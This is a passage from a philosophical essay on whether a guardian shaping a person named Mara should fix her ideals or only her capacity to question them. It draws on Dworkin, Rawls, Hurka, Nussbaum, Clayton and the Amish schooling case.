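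However, the argument may rule out too much, because a guardian also arranges Mara's circumstances when it delays her gear. The guardian makes them harder instead of simpler, but it still decides in advance what she will face. The best reply is that at forty she has asked for help in becoming patient, and she still takes on the difficulty herself, just as a climber who hires a guide to choose a hard route still does the climbing. At six, Mara had not asked for anything, so the argument counts more heavily against the steering in her childhood than against the trial.

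Dworkin also thinks justice helps define the right challenge, so that injustice can make a life worse even if the person copes with it brilliantly. If no one should have a guardian's power over another person's circumstances, Mara's life is worse in one respect, however well she handles her trials and even if she approves.

### Fixing only the capacities

A guardian could avoid choosing ideals by aiming only at the capacities people need to judge them, such as the ability to follow an argument against their own ideal, imagine living by another, and act on a change of mind. A similar capacity is central to John Rawls's view of citizens, who need to be able to form, revise and pursue a conception of the good. *Prudential Perfectionism* proposes a related idea, that what is good for people depends on flourishing as valuers rather than as human beings. This could make the ability to value things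 well more important than any particular trait.

This standard assumes much less about what is good for people than Hurka's does, and someone other than the guardian could check it. An examiner could ask Mara for the best case against patience, and find out whether she could afford to leave her workshop if it convinced her. The obedient Mara would probably fail because, although she may be able to repeat objections to obedience, she would wait for permission before acting on them.

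Critics could still call this perfectionism about autonomy, since many people don't think a good life needs much questioning. In 1972, the US Supreme Court allowed Amish parents to take their children out of school after the eighth grade. The parents believed high school would draw their children away from a humble religious life. A guardian that trained those children to question every ideal would side against their parents. Clayton objects to enrolling children in any controversial way of life, so he would have to ask whether the examined life is a controversial one.

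One reply is that having the capacity to question an ideal doesn't oblige anyone to use it. A nun can take a vow of obedience and still be able to question it. This helps with adults, but children develop the capacity only by practising it. A faith that depends on never asking certain questions will lose more followers through that practice than one that welcomes them. The standard is therefore not neutral, even if nobody intends it to discourage any particular faith.

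A better reply gives a different reason for the standard. The guardian should protect people's ability to question because people who can't question the guardian can't tell anyone when it has gone wrong. It need not think that reflective people live better lives. This reason would justify enough training to make complaint possible, but not trials meant to turn everyone into a philosopher. Some perfectionism remains, since children would get the training whether or not they or their parents wanted it. That seems acceptable, because otherwise a guardian could raise people who were unable to object to anything it did.

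The standard should therefore set a minimum. Suppose we could score people's ability to question their ideals from 0 to 10, and a patient Mara would score 8.0, a bold Mara 8.1 and an obedient Mara 2. A minimum of 6 would rule out making her obedient but allow either of the other two. If the guardian had to maximize the score, it would have to make her bold, even though that would raise her score by only 0.1 over patience.

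The difference might be larger in practice, because patience can make Mara slow to complain. But boldness might make her less likely to stop and think, so it is unclear which ideal would do better overall. The richer accounts don't clearly favour either one. Restoring a tower clock and crossing the ice both take long, complicated plans, which Hurka looks for, and people can live either life above all of Nussbaum's thresholds.

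That leaves most of Mara's life undecided, including where she lives, who her friends are and how likely she is to drown.
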